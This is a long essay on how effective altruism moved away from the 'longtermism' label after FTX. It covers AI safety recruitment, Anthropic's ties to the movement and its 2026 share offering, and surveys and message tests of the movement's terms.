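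Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from 2026, argues that the field needs ordinary people who are angry about lost jobs, surveillance and data centres. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told the magazine that Congress would legislate on AI regardless, and would leave out the concerns of a movement that stayed out of politics. The commentator Anton Leicht feared that a popular movement would drop existential risk, since child safety and bans on data centres draw bigger crowds. This is Reardon's worry applied to a coalition. In a poll cited in the article, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, which supports both men to some extent. Campaigners may therefore find few supporters if they talk only about extinction, but supporters drawn by other issues may not mind if the campaign drops it.

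### The charge of a "PR mentality"

MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, argued that effective altruism had become too timid. After FTX, he wrote, the movement's core had adopted a "PR mentality", asking what was good for its brand instead of which ideas were true and important. He understood why people had reacted that way at first, but the habit had lasted, and he thought it had failed even as public relations. Online discussion had withered, and more people had come to see effective altruism as a "legacy movement".

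He also thought caution was pointless, because the movement would be controversial anyway and had little to lose by saying what it believed. The left disliked its billionaires, the right disliked its support for regulating AI, and many people in technology blamed it for OpenAI's brief dismissal of Sam Altman. MacAskill had the impression that the movement's communications staff wanted to play down how much of its work concerned AI, at a time when AI safety groups were keeping away from effective altruism.

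MacAskill's charge rests mostly on his impressions. Discussion on the Forum could also have declined because its best writers were busy working on AI, as he said several of them had told him. He was also an unusual person to make the charge, because he had promoted his own book with the help of a PR firm. He did say that he had no objection to careful wording, only to people choosing what to argue for based on the brand.

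In a footnote, MacAskill quoted Zabel's advice to put less emphasis on effective altruism and longtermism when recruiting. He thought the advice might have been right in 2022, but that "the pendulum" had swung too far the other way after FTX and the rapid progress in AI. Zabel replied that she agreed, but she disputed his claim that most of the movement's leading thinkers seemed to have "abandoned" it. She believed that most of them still held its values and worked on AI for its reasons, but no longer thought that spending time on the movement itself was the best way to achieve its goals. MacAskill strongly agreed.

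If Zabel was right, experienced people changed what they talked about but kept their reasons, while newcomers got different reasons from the start. Her claim is hard to check, as she acknowledged, because outsiders can't easily tell people who have gone quiet about their motives from people who have lost them. Some people have gone further than staying quiet and have publicly disowned effective altruism.

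CEA took a different view of the brand from MacAskill. It made improving the brand a priority, partly to attract recruits. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* set a 2026 target of at least 10–15% growth at each level of involvement. A former employee, who managed grants there until March 2026, responded with a long criticism. CEA said it wanted "honest and positive" messages, and the critic asked what it would do when the truth was not positive. The critic argued that FTX had damaged trust more than the brand, because leaders of the movement had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried, and that better publicity can't repair that trust unless the movement also becomes more trustworthy.

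The critic, who ran a programme from 2018 to 2021 that paid organisers of local groups, also admitted it had been a mistake to judge the groups largely by whether members got jobs that seemed important. An organiser who gave a member careers advice could lose funding if the member chose something else. The critic concluded that anyone whose real purpose was to get people into AI safety should recruit for it directly. A long-standing member replied that people like them still thought hard about how to do good, but less often on the Forum, and that shorter AI timelines left less time for debate.

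### Whether the new recruits choose different work

MacAskill predicted in 2022 that people who joined only because they were worried about extinction would neglect other ways the future could go badly. Three years later he described a shortage that seems to fit that prediction. MATS and similar programmes were producing a steady supply of AI safety researchers, but hardly anyone was being trained to work on the welfare of AI systems, on how AI might help a small group seize power, or on who should govern outer space. He thought someone who made progress on one of these problems could do more good than an additional safety researcher.

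The shortage has other explanations, though. A technical safety researcher at an AI company could start on about $1 million a year, including shares, while no one paid that much for research on the rights of machines. MacAskill admitted that the neglected subjects had few organisations to join, so even a convinced longtermist might sensibly do something else first. Longtermists had not funded much of this work in 2022 either.

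*AI safety field building vs EA CB* suggests, with low confidence, that the most involved students in AI safety groups were asking how to reduce existential risk as much as possible, not just picking the most interesting puzzle. The author also guessed that many, perhaps most, of the people already working full-time on AI risk were not motivated mainly by concern for future people. But the AI safety groups had put less emphasis on careful reasoning, and the author worried that people without strong moral commitments might be less likely to change their careers. Some might also go on to make AI more powerful. The author thought recruitment would still be worthwhile if it produced ten ordinary researchers who did so for every safety researcher.

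People who came through effective altruism seem over-represented among the field's leaders. MacAskill quoted a list by Caleb Parikh of influential people with ties to the movement, which included Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Ajeya Cotra. But when most of them started, there were few other ways into the field. Nanda, at least, was also not really a longtermist.

The choice of work also depends on how soon a recruit can be useful. MacAskill assumed that a typical student needs three years before contributing to AI safety, so one who joined a group in 2025 would start contributing in 2028, perhaps too late to help if AGI came early. He thought student groups should teach more about problems that would still matter after AGI. In 2026 Kairos estimated that the most promising people in its programmes needed only five to nine months, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. If that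 also holds for more than the best few, his argument about timing is weaker, and groups have more reason to send students straight into safety research.

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows students of similar ability from both kinds of group for several years and records the jobs they take, which would settle the matter. Within technical AI safety, there may be little difference, because a researcher trying to stop a model from deceiving its users does much the same work whether she is thinking of her children or of people in the distant future. Her motive is more likely to matter when she chooses her next project, especially if AI turns out to be controllable and the remaining question is what people should do with it.

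## Anthropic and the label of effective altruism

Some of the people these programmes train go on to work for AI companies. Of the large ones, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the closest ties to effective altruism, but its leaders deny being effective altruists. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left mainly because they did not think OpenAI's leaders took safety seriously enough. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so its founders' beliefs now interest many people outside effective altruism.

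### The ties

The ties began with global health. A *New York Times* investigation traced them back to 2008, when Dario Amodei got involved with GiveWell. In *My donation for 2009*, Amodei (2010) told GiveWell's readers how he had chosen a charity, about a year before effective altruism had a name. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) retells his reasoning. Amodei had $10,000 to give and was deciding between a group that fought tuberculosis in adults and one that vaccinated African children. He leaned towards the tuberculosis group because he thought an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's, but later changed his mind. Anyone choosing between two charities has to compare them somehow, and Amodei did it where readers could argue with him, though Shultz finds it unbecoming to put numbers on lives like this.

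He became friends with Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, who later ran the longtermist half of Open Philanthropy. In the mid-2010s Karnofsky and the Amodeis shared a house in San Francisco. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei in 2017, and the couple wrote on their wedding website that they were "both excited about effective altruism". Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave, was once married to William MacAskill. Many of the company's other early staff came from the movement, according to Nolan.

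Some of the first investors did too. According to Huxiu's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026), a hostile Chinese history of the company, Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz also took part. FTX invested $500 million the following year, and when it went bankrupt its estate still held just under 8% of Anthropic. The estate sold all its shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped to repay FTX's customers. (At the price of the 2026 share offering, 1% of the company was worth about $15 billion.) Shultz lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among Anthropic's largest investors before it went public.

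### The OpenAI board crisis

Dario Amodei publicly declined the label in July 2023, eight months after FTX collapsed and before effective altruism's second scandal. He told a *New York Times* podcast that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it".

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who dismissed him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been on the board of Effective Ventures in Britain. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. In the meantime, the directors had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined both.

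The board never gave effective altruism, or even AI safety, as its reason for firing Altman. Toner later said that he had withheld information from the directors, for example by not telling them about ChatGPT before its release. But many people in technology concluded that effective altruists had nearly destroyed a successful company because they feared its product. The *Wall Street Journal* presented the crisis as another blow to a movement already damaged by Bankman-Fried.

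Effective altruists disagreed about how much FTX still mattered to this coverage. One searched for articles on effective altruism and OpenAI and found that all the top results mentioned FTX. Another looked through Twitter posts and found the first mention of FTX in the 36th, though a search sorted by date then turned up three in the first ten. These samples are tiny, but they suggest journalists connected the two events more consistently than other people did.

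After FTX, critics could call effective altruists dishonest or gullible. After the OpenAI crisis, investors could also worry that an effective altruist on a company's board might wreck their investment on principle. Anthropic was especially exposed to this worry because the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a gradually increasing number of its directors, so prospective investors had good reason to ask what the trustees believed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, had described the arrangement less than three weeks before Altman's dismissal.

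### Whether the denials mislead

Anthropic's leaders sounded more distant from effective altruism by March 2025, when *Wired* asked them about it. Daniela Amodei said "I don't identify with that terminology", called it "a bit of an outdated term" and said she was not an expert on it. Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a Forum post, compared these answers with the two women's biographies. Its title came from the OpenAI board's complaint about Altman.

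An effective altruist writing on Substack used the same answers to illustrate a wider habit. People who would happily have called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 had taken to saying they were "EA-adjacent". He didn't mind anyone going quiet about the movement or explaining AI risk without it. His objection was to evasive answers when somebody asked directly. A person who asks Daniela Amodei about effective altruism probably knows whom she married, so the evasion fools nobody and makes an innocent association look shameful. She could have said that her husband was prominent in the movement while she herself only gave part of her income to effective charities. (He stopped short of calling the answers lies, and allowed that *Wired* might have quoted them unfairly.)

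He attributed this to the trauma of FTX. People had watched a student philosophy club become a movement with tens of billions of dollars, then lose more than half of it in a few days. They came to believe the whole world blamed them, though most of it had barely heard of them. He also pointed out that each person who drops the label makes it more damaging for those who keep it.

Several people who replied on the Forum thought there were better explanations than trauma. One was that Anthropic's staff disagree with the movement about AI. Effective altruists who work on AI safety generally think it very important to debate whether anyone should try to build human-level AI, and Anthropic has already decided to try. Its staff therefore have a reason to distance themselves from the movement, and would have had one even without FTX.

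Other replies were about the label itself. One commenter drew a comparison with Christianity, saying that a liberal Episcopalian might reasonably hesitate to say "yes, I'm a Christian" to someone who had only met Mormons if there was no time to explain. Some members had left because they had lost trust in the movement's leaders. One commenter recalled a strong norm against the label even before FTX, on the view that effective altruism was a question rather than an identity, and said that many people in Britain who worked on the movement's causes had avoided it before 2020. One commenter admitted to describing themselves as adjacent but could not tell whether the reason was disagreement, status, job prospects or a wish to be liked. Askell displays her Giving What We Can pledge on her own website, which suggests that she is not trying to hide her past.

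The disagreement about AI became much more visible in 2026. On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a joint statement against the company. The signatories objected that Anthropic warns that AI which builds more powerful AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". The next day more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company over safety in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was still trying to show that careful development could succeed commercially, so that its competitors would have to compete on safety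 too.

But Daniela Amodei did not give disagreement as her reason in 2025. She could have said that she shared many of the movement's values but thought it was wrong about whether to build advanced AI, which would have been easy to understand and harder to mock. She came closer to saying this in another interview, where she compared Anthropic's position to overlapping with a political ideology without having a political affiliation. The critics also disagree with Anthropic out of worry about AI, and many of them are not effective altruists. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, has denied being one.

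Anthropic's leaders most likely had honest reasons not to call themselves effective altruists, and commercial reasons to understate how well they knew the movement. The honest reasons justify Dario Amodei's answer in 2023, but they do much less to justify his sister's claim that she is no expert on it, given the household she lives in.

### The label as an accusation

The label is useful to opponents of AI regulation because it lets them attack a warning by attacking the people who give it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, argued that organisations tied to effective altruism formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that was pushing for tougher rules. The *New York Post* called the movement a "wacky cult" and the *Daily Caller* called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel", according to an AFP report published by eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its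 own story* (2026).

In late September 2026, a memo that put Dario Amodei at the centre of the accusation began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy, which they reported on in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. A political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House wrote it, so AFP's description of it as a "White House memo" makes it sound more official than it was. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", named both Amodeis among the people who built the movement's network, and called their family ties "the Anthropic knot".

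The adviser also accused the movement of putting foreigners before citizens, "shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds before Americans. These are hostile descriptions of real concerns. Good Ventures had stopped funding work on two of them, shrimp and digital minds, in 2024, partly because of how they looked to outsiders, but the adviser still used them to criticize the movement.

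Trump's allies had reasons to attack Amodei that were unrelated to moral philosophy. In February Trump had said he was ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic and the administration were still in court that autumn. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies considered Amodei an easy target because of his politics as well as his work on safety. The two sides continued to deal with each other after the attack, and Amodei signed the White House accord on AI five days after Curi and Caputo's article appeared.

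Three years of denials did not protect Amodei either. The adviser ignored them, as did David Strom of the conservative site HotAir in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026). The Substack writer's prediction that evasion would not work looks right so far. The attacks might still have been worse if Amodei had embraced the label, since his opponents could then have quoted him.

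Hostility to the movement also comes from outside the right. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and dangerous. The economist Elizabeth Scharpf, who founded a health enterprise, criticised the movement from the perspective of international development. In Scharpf (2026), *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, she reminds effective altruists that they did not invent cost-effective philanthropy.

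In the autumn of 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main organisation, was talking more and trying to attract the curiosity that Anthropic's leaders were trying to avoid. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that effective altruism's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them in good faith, and that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to explain them. He also said it was wrong to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health had received much more of the money for years.

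### Effective altruism or longtermism

Someone can disown effective altruism and keep longtermism, or the other way round. A donor who gives a tenth of her income to malaria charities and has no interest in the distant future is an effective altruist but not a longtermist. An engineer who designs a nuclear waste store to last 100,000 years may care a great deal about distant generations without having heard of effective altruism.

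The statements by Anthropic's leaders are about effective altruism. Daniela Amodei called the movement's name outdated, and neither she nor Askell mentioned longtermism in their answers. The donation that Dario Amodei described in 2010 was meant to help people alive at the time. Of the memo's four accusations, only the one about "future hypothetical people" is aimed at longtermism. Anthropic's case is therefore good evidence that being an effective altruist became a disadvantage, but it does little to show whether anyone stopped believing that the distant future matters.

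Anthropic has kept the vocabulary of the long term. Its certificate of incorporation commits it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and the trust that elects directors has "Long-Term" in its name. This wording is weak evidence of longtermism, because executives call all sorts of plans long-term. A benefit that lasted 30 years would qualify, whereas longtermists have in mind thousands or millions of years.

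The size of the danger Dario Amodei sees also makes his views on future generations hard to infer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Neel Nanda thought a 1% chance was reason enough to work on the problem, whatever one believes about people in the distant future.

### The filings and the founders' money

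On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document American companies must file before selling shares to the public. In it, the company told investors that worry about existential risk existed "within our organization", and listed Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. The company also repeated a promise Amodei had announced in January that each of the seven founders would give away 80% of their shares.

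He said he made the pledge because of inequality. He had written in January that people should worry about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and that people who got rich from AI had a duty to deal with its economic effects. Effective altruists could accept this argument, but so could most social democrats, and it doesn't depend on any view about the distant future.

The promise is also weaker than it sounds. Anthropic told investors that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when to give, how much at a time, or to whom. They would lose little power by giving the shares away. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and a founder can give away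 98% of their own stake and still have a say in how to cast those votes. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the board.

The founders' shares are one of three large sources of money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes all three, and the table gives their value at the 23 November closing price of $87.64 a share.

| Source | Approximate value | Timing |
|---|---|---|
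| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Restrictions on sale for up to a year; not legally binding |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | $70 billion | Restrictions on sale for up to 180 days |

The employees' money is the most likely to reach the movement's causes. About half of the staff take part in the donation scheme, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. Some employees have reportedly suggested they will give to organisations close to effective altruism. If they gave a tenth of the $70 billion to those organisations, the $7 billion would be about 17 times the annual giving of all the movement's donors in 2021.

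The company's own gifts have so far followed a different pattern. In November Anthropic promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first recipients included a food bank, a winter shelter and the local firefighters' toy programme. GiveWell was founded to argue that the same money would do far more good in poorer countries. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and ways of addressing them, and $150 million to a fellowship that places people early in their careers at non-profits. The company says the Public Benefit Fund may support charities or pay particular groups of people directly.

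As of early December 2026, nobody can tell from how Anthropic's founders give away their money whether they still think like effective altruists. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until that November.

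## Whether people changed their beliefs or their words

Outsiders can only guess at the motives of Anthropic's founders, but other effective altruists have publicly debated their own motives. The fullest debate began on 27 November 2023, when Barnes listed several organisations that were replacing "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risks" and guessed that they were doing so almost entirely for public relations. If that was the only reason, he wrote, the change "feels somewhat deceptive".

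### The charge of deception

Barnes's argument has four premises.

1. It is wrong to persuade people to do something for one reason when you want them to do it for another, unless you are open about this.
2. Organisations now ask people to help prevent catastrophes because these threaten people alive today.
3. The organisations' own reason is still longtermist.
4. They have hardly admitted that they changed their message, or explained why.

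He was unsure about the third premise and only mildly opposed the change, which he expected to bring more money and staff to work he thought good. He found the speed of the change disorienting, since the movement had gone from "yay longtermism!" at the launch of MacAskill's book to more or less disowning the word about a year later.

The first premise is too broad. A woman who cycles to work for the sake of the climate can tell a colleague that cycling is cheaper without deceiving him, as long as it is cheaper. Similarly, a longtermist who warns people that AI may kill them misleads them only if she thinks this danger is not a good enough reason to act. Barnes suspected that it often wasn't, guessing with little confidence that helping animals or poor people directly does more for those now alive than trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. His charge therefore depends on that comparison as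 well as on people's motives.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI safety but isn't a longtermist, rejected the third premise. She objected that the phrase "PR concerns" made it sound as if everyone doing the real work were a longtermist who talked about catastrophes only to appeal to the public. She expected there to be more people like her, both in the field and among the people its members wanted to attract, and thought the new wording would help build a broader coalition.

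Zabel wrote, "This isn't mostly a PR thing for me", and noted that she had drafted her memo before the FTX scandal. At the time, it seemed to her that many recruiters cared mainly about AI or other catastrophes but used terms inherited from the movement's history that described their interests less well. Shorter AI timelines had since moved her substantially further towards "global catastrophic risks".

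Barnes had not considered that someone might keep the same moral views but change their mind about AI. The sooner they expect transformative AI, the more reason they have to talk about the danger to people alive today, even if they find longtermism as convincing as before. The date of Zabel's draft rules out FTX as her original reason, but public relations in a broader sense could still have been one, because the memo was about how to recruit people.

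Barnes was partly right that organisations had not explained themselves. Zabel and Giving What We Can had already given their reasons, but Open Philanthropy did not explain its portfolio's new name until the following March.

Another commenter, Stephen Clare, suggested talking about "caring for future generations". He thought the phrase had warm associations and would connect the movement to environmentalists and indigenous traditions. Using the phrase would also have answered the charge of deception, because it states the longtermist reason in ordinary words. Two of the three new names on Barnes's list referred to risk instead, and the third was the Emerging Challenges Fund.

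Arepo, who had also criticised Zabel's memo, thought the older messages were the dishonest ones. In 2022 Neel Nanda and Scott Alexander had recommended telling people that AI or a pandemic might kill them and everyone they knew. Arepo called this "very misleading" if the speaker ignores disasters that more than one person in 10,000 would survive. Arepo read Zabel as likewise proposing to present the work differently without taking any more interest in disasters that humanity would survive. Arepo would welcome it if organisations were now sincerely concerned about those disasters.

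This charge doesn't fit Nanda very well, because he gave people alive today more weight than people in the distant future, although both probabilities in his pitch were for extinction. The charge better fits a longtermist funder that renames its programme but keeps the same list of dangers, as Open Philanthropy did.

Marketing had also shaped the term "longtermism", since MacAskill chose its meaning partly for its appeal. Torres argued in 2022 that "potentialism" would be a more accurate name for a philosophy about fulfilling humanity's potential in space. Arepo was uncomfortable with how hard the movement had promoted *What We Owe the Future*, especially because MacAskill was a trustee of the charity that was doing so much for his career. Arepo thought the sudden reversal that troubled Barnes was as good a reason to regret adopting longtermism as to regret dropping it.

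Arepo also weakly doubted that a shift was happening at all. Organisations within Effective Ventures still seemed to favour longtermist projects, and the movement's global health fund had closed while the Long-Term Future Fund was still open. That fund has since closed too.

### What people meant by "dead"

Eight months later, two people described longtermism as a thing of the past. They were replying to *In the last 2 years, what surprising ideas has EA championed*, in which Young (2024) asked what the movement had changed its mind about. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities said that longtermism felt "very antiquated", and that people had abandoned it because they now had to deal with AI risk within ten years. Many who used to work on longtermism, he said, had moved to pandemics and AI, and many had deleted "effective altruism" from their LinkedIn profiles and were taking meetings in Washington.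 He thought that *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the approach of superhuman AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the FTX Future Fund, captured the mood of 2024 much better than MacAskill's book did.

Sarah Levin objected that this was a history of funding, public discussion and tactics, whereas Young had asked about ideas. She wrote that an effective altruist in 2014 would have been familiar with nearly everything in the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Wildeford replied that there had been plenty of new thinking about how to reduce AI risk, including the "responsible scaling policies" under which companies add safeguards as their models become more dangerous. That is true, but this thinking concerns what to do about the risk, and he did not mention any new argument against longtermism.

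A commenter called JWS went further than Wildeford, saying that longtermism, especially strong longtermism, was "dead" as a driving idea for effective altruism. JWS expected nobody to justify the movement's future work in longtermist terms, and saw this as a kind of collective admission of error. Jamie Harris was confused by the claim and asked whether it meant that people no longer believed in longtermism, that it no longer made a difference to their decisions, or that it was no longer a good way to motivate people.

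Nearly all of JWS's evidence was about longtermism's public image. The book had come out at almost the worst possible time, and people now linked longtermism with Bankman-Fried. Coverage in the news and on Twitter was almost entirely negative, Google searches for the word were declining, and no leader or large organisation was still defending it in public. JWS was unsure what effective altruists believed, but suspected that many had never been convinced and had either deferred to others or joined when longtermism was already in favour. JWS personally considered the difficulty of predicting far-future effects a more or less decisive objection. JWS's conclusion was narrower than "dead" had suggested, namely that FTX, rows within the movement and the OpenAI board crisis had finished longtermism "at least as the public facing justification of EA" between November 2022 and November 2023.

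Harris pointed out that 80,000 Hours still defended longtermism. He also thought longtermism mattered for choices within AI and biosecurity, and clearly mattered for work on preventing astronomical suffering.

### Whether effective altruists still believe it

Rethink Priorities surveys the movement every year or two. In November and December 2022, it asked for the first time whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, a view close to strong longtermism (Elsey and Moss, *EA Survey*, 2024). Of roughly 3,000 respondents, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed. The answers peaked at "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree," with fewer people choosing the middle option.

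The next survey had about 1,850 respondents. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found that average agreement had fallen by about 0.1 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one respondent in ten moving down one step. The average was close to neutral, and respondents were still split into two camps. Belief in longtermism, as measured by the only question about it in both surveys, therefore hardly changed in the two years when organisations were dropping the word from their names.

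This evidence has gaps. Rethink Priorities first asked the question during the weeks when FTX was collapsing, so the 2022 figure would already reflect any immediate loss of faith. People who left the movement in 2023 probably did not take the 2024 survey. Neither survey measured belief in the weaker claim that MacAskill's book defends, which more people may accept.

Another survey, which the company AE Studio ran in the spring of 2024, at first seems to show less support. AE Studio recruited about 250 effective altruists through online forums and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Almost all of them spent more than five hours a week working on a cause. About 30% thought the movement's shift towards longtermist causes had been good, while 35% disagreed. Only 25% wanted those causes to be the movement's main focus, and 45% did not.

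David Moss, who runs the surveys at Rethink Priorities, disputed AE Studio's conclusion that effective altruists were "lukewarm" about longtermism. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, he argued that the movement was divided and that its most involved members favoured longtermist causes more strongly. More than 500 of his respondents worked for effective altruist organisations, and as a group they gave AI and biosecurity the highest priority. AE Studio replied that its survey responses had a single peak near the neutral option.

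Some of the disagreement probably arises because these figures leave out technical AI safety researchers, whom AE Studio surveyed separately. That group includes many of the people most likely to support longtermist causes. Moss also noted that someone can favour a cause and still be neutral about whether the whole movement should have shifted towards it.

AE Studio's respondents also predicted how other effective altruists would answer. They expected more than 40% to agree with each statement, far more than did. So even in 2024, after several organisations had stopped using the word "longtermism", people active in the movement overestimated how keen their colleagues were on the idea. This fits JWS's suspicion that many had only deferred to others. Some of the people who stopped talking about longtermism may never have believed in it.

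### Whether it still affects decisions

Before 2022, effective altruists were moving towards longtermist causes. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining, and 54% of those had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. A year later Moss and Schmiess found that support for such causes rose with involvement in the movement.

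That pattern continued after the FTX scandal. In late 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to causes that Elsey and Moss classed as longtermist, such as AI and biosecurity, and 13% gave it only to causes such as global poverty. In 2024, highly engaged respondents wanted about 39% of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes, while less engaged respondents wanted 30%.

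But these causes did not all move together. Between 2022 and 2024, AI rose level with global health at the top of the list, and 35% of respondents called AI the top priority. Animal welfare was the only other cause to rise, and biosecurity fell. News about AI is a better explanation for this than growing belief in longtermism, which should have raised biosecurity too, since an engineered pandemic could also cause human extinction.

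Elsey and Moss also found that, in 2022, agreement with the statement about the long-term future had a correlation of 0.46 with a preference for longtermist causes, where zero would mean no connection and one a perfect connection. This accounts for about a fifth of the variation in people's preferences. Willingness to support long shots with large potential benefits predicted those preferences about equally well. By 2024, longtermists were still more likely to give AI a high priority, but Pedersen and Moss found no link between belief in longtermism and support for work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons. Support for those two causes would probably be about the same if nobody were a longtermist.

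JWS objected to calling any of these "longtermist causes", because longtermism is a reason for choosing a cause and people can choose these for other reasons. Moss agreed, but said the same people tend to favour all of them and that he knew of no better label. The 2024 survey had a similar problem. It asked what share of resources should go to "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)" causes, and respondents chose about 35% on average. Someone who expects AI to kill her by 2035 might count AI risk under that heading, so the figure does not show how much of the movement's spending its members would base on longtermism.

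After a conference in London earlier in 2024, JWS wrote in *JWS's Shortform* that many people were uncomfortable that movement-building money was going to longtermism and AI safety. JWS was not sure the complaints were accurate, but thought that a version of effective altruism devoted to those two causes had lost its authority and still controlled much of the money. A few weeks or months later, JWS called longtermism dead. Both statements could be true if grantmakers had stopped defending their reasons in public but still acted on them.

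By 2026 some longtermists were making different decisions. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days*, observed that they had become more concerned about ways AI could go badly without killing everyone. MacAskill thought people who worried only about extinction would neglect these dangers, so the change is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if longtermism had stopped mattering. Yet Hutchinson had seen little discussion that justified the change by its effects on the very long run. She thought it might be a response to faster AI progress, better prospects for controlling AI or worries about the American government, but it might also have social causes, so she was unsure how far to change her own mind.

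### Whether the new words work better

When Barnes attributed the new wording to public relations in 2023, Moss replied that nobody had shown it was better public relations. Rethink Priorities had privately tested many messages, and the results of such tests often surprised him, but none of that work was designed to compare "longtermism" with alternative names. He was trying to raise money for tests that would. His proposal on Manifund, *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, said that people had been debating these names largely on speculation. One potential donor wondered whether others had held back because testing a movement's message on focus groups looked inauthentic. Moss thought it was more likely that no single organisation wanted to pay because the results would be slightly useful to many.

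Open Philanthropy eventually provided the missing funding for the experiments. Longterm Wiki records a grant of $88,240 in April 2024 from its Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team, which had already dropped "longtermism" from its name.

In one of three pilot studies that Rethink Priorities published in November 2024, about 2,100 American adults rated terms connected with effective altruism. A third saw only the names, a third saw only descriptions, and the rest saw both. The description of longtermism used the weak definition and mentioned effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". Longtermism did badly in all three groups. Many people were neutral about the other unfamiliar names and more positive when they read what the names meant, but explaining longtermism did not improve its ratings. Respondents chose longtermism least often as their favourite item and most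 often as their least favourite. Both the name and the idea were therefore less popular than the alternatives.

In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated names paired with descriptions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average scores Moss reported and his estimates of how often a person would prefer AI safety to each of the others.

| Idea | Average score | People who would rate AI safety higher |
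|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Since 4 is the midpoint of the scale, the British respondents slightly liked longtermism, but they liked everything else more. They were also least interested in learning more about longtermism and most interested in learning more about global catastrophic risk reduction. Younger people were somewhat more favourable to longtermism than older people, but it performed poorly with them too.

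These results support the organisations that changed their wording, with some reservations. The description of global catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, while the description of longtermism was abstract, so respondents may have been reacting to the concrete examples. Respondents who liked an idea also wouldn't necessarily join a movement or change careers. Rethink Priorities warned that some longtermist arguments might still do better than arguments about catastrophe. In 2022, MacAskill had cited its earlier tests, in which a message about people's grandchildren did well.

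The results were also hard to predict. Moss set up six prediction markets, in which people bet on which of two ideas the public would prefer or want to learn about, and the favourite lost in four. Bettors did correctly expect Americans to prefer "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism", giving it a 70% chance. An organisation that made the same guess in 2023 was right, but had no published test to confirm it.

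The remaining study tested milder and more controversial descriptions of the same causes on about 1,400 Americans. The milder description of AI work was about making AI safe through research and regulation, while the more controversial one mentioned the risk of human extinction. People generally preferred the milder descriptions, though the size of the preference varied widely. For pandemics, mentioning the possible destruction of humanity made no clear difference, perhaps because COVID-19 had made such warnings seem less alarmist.

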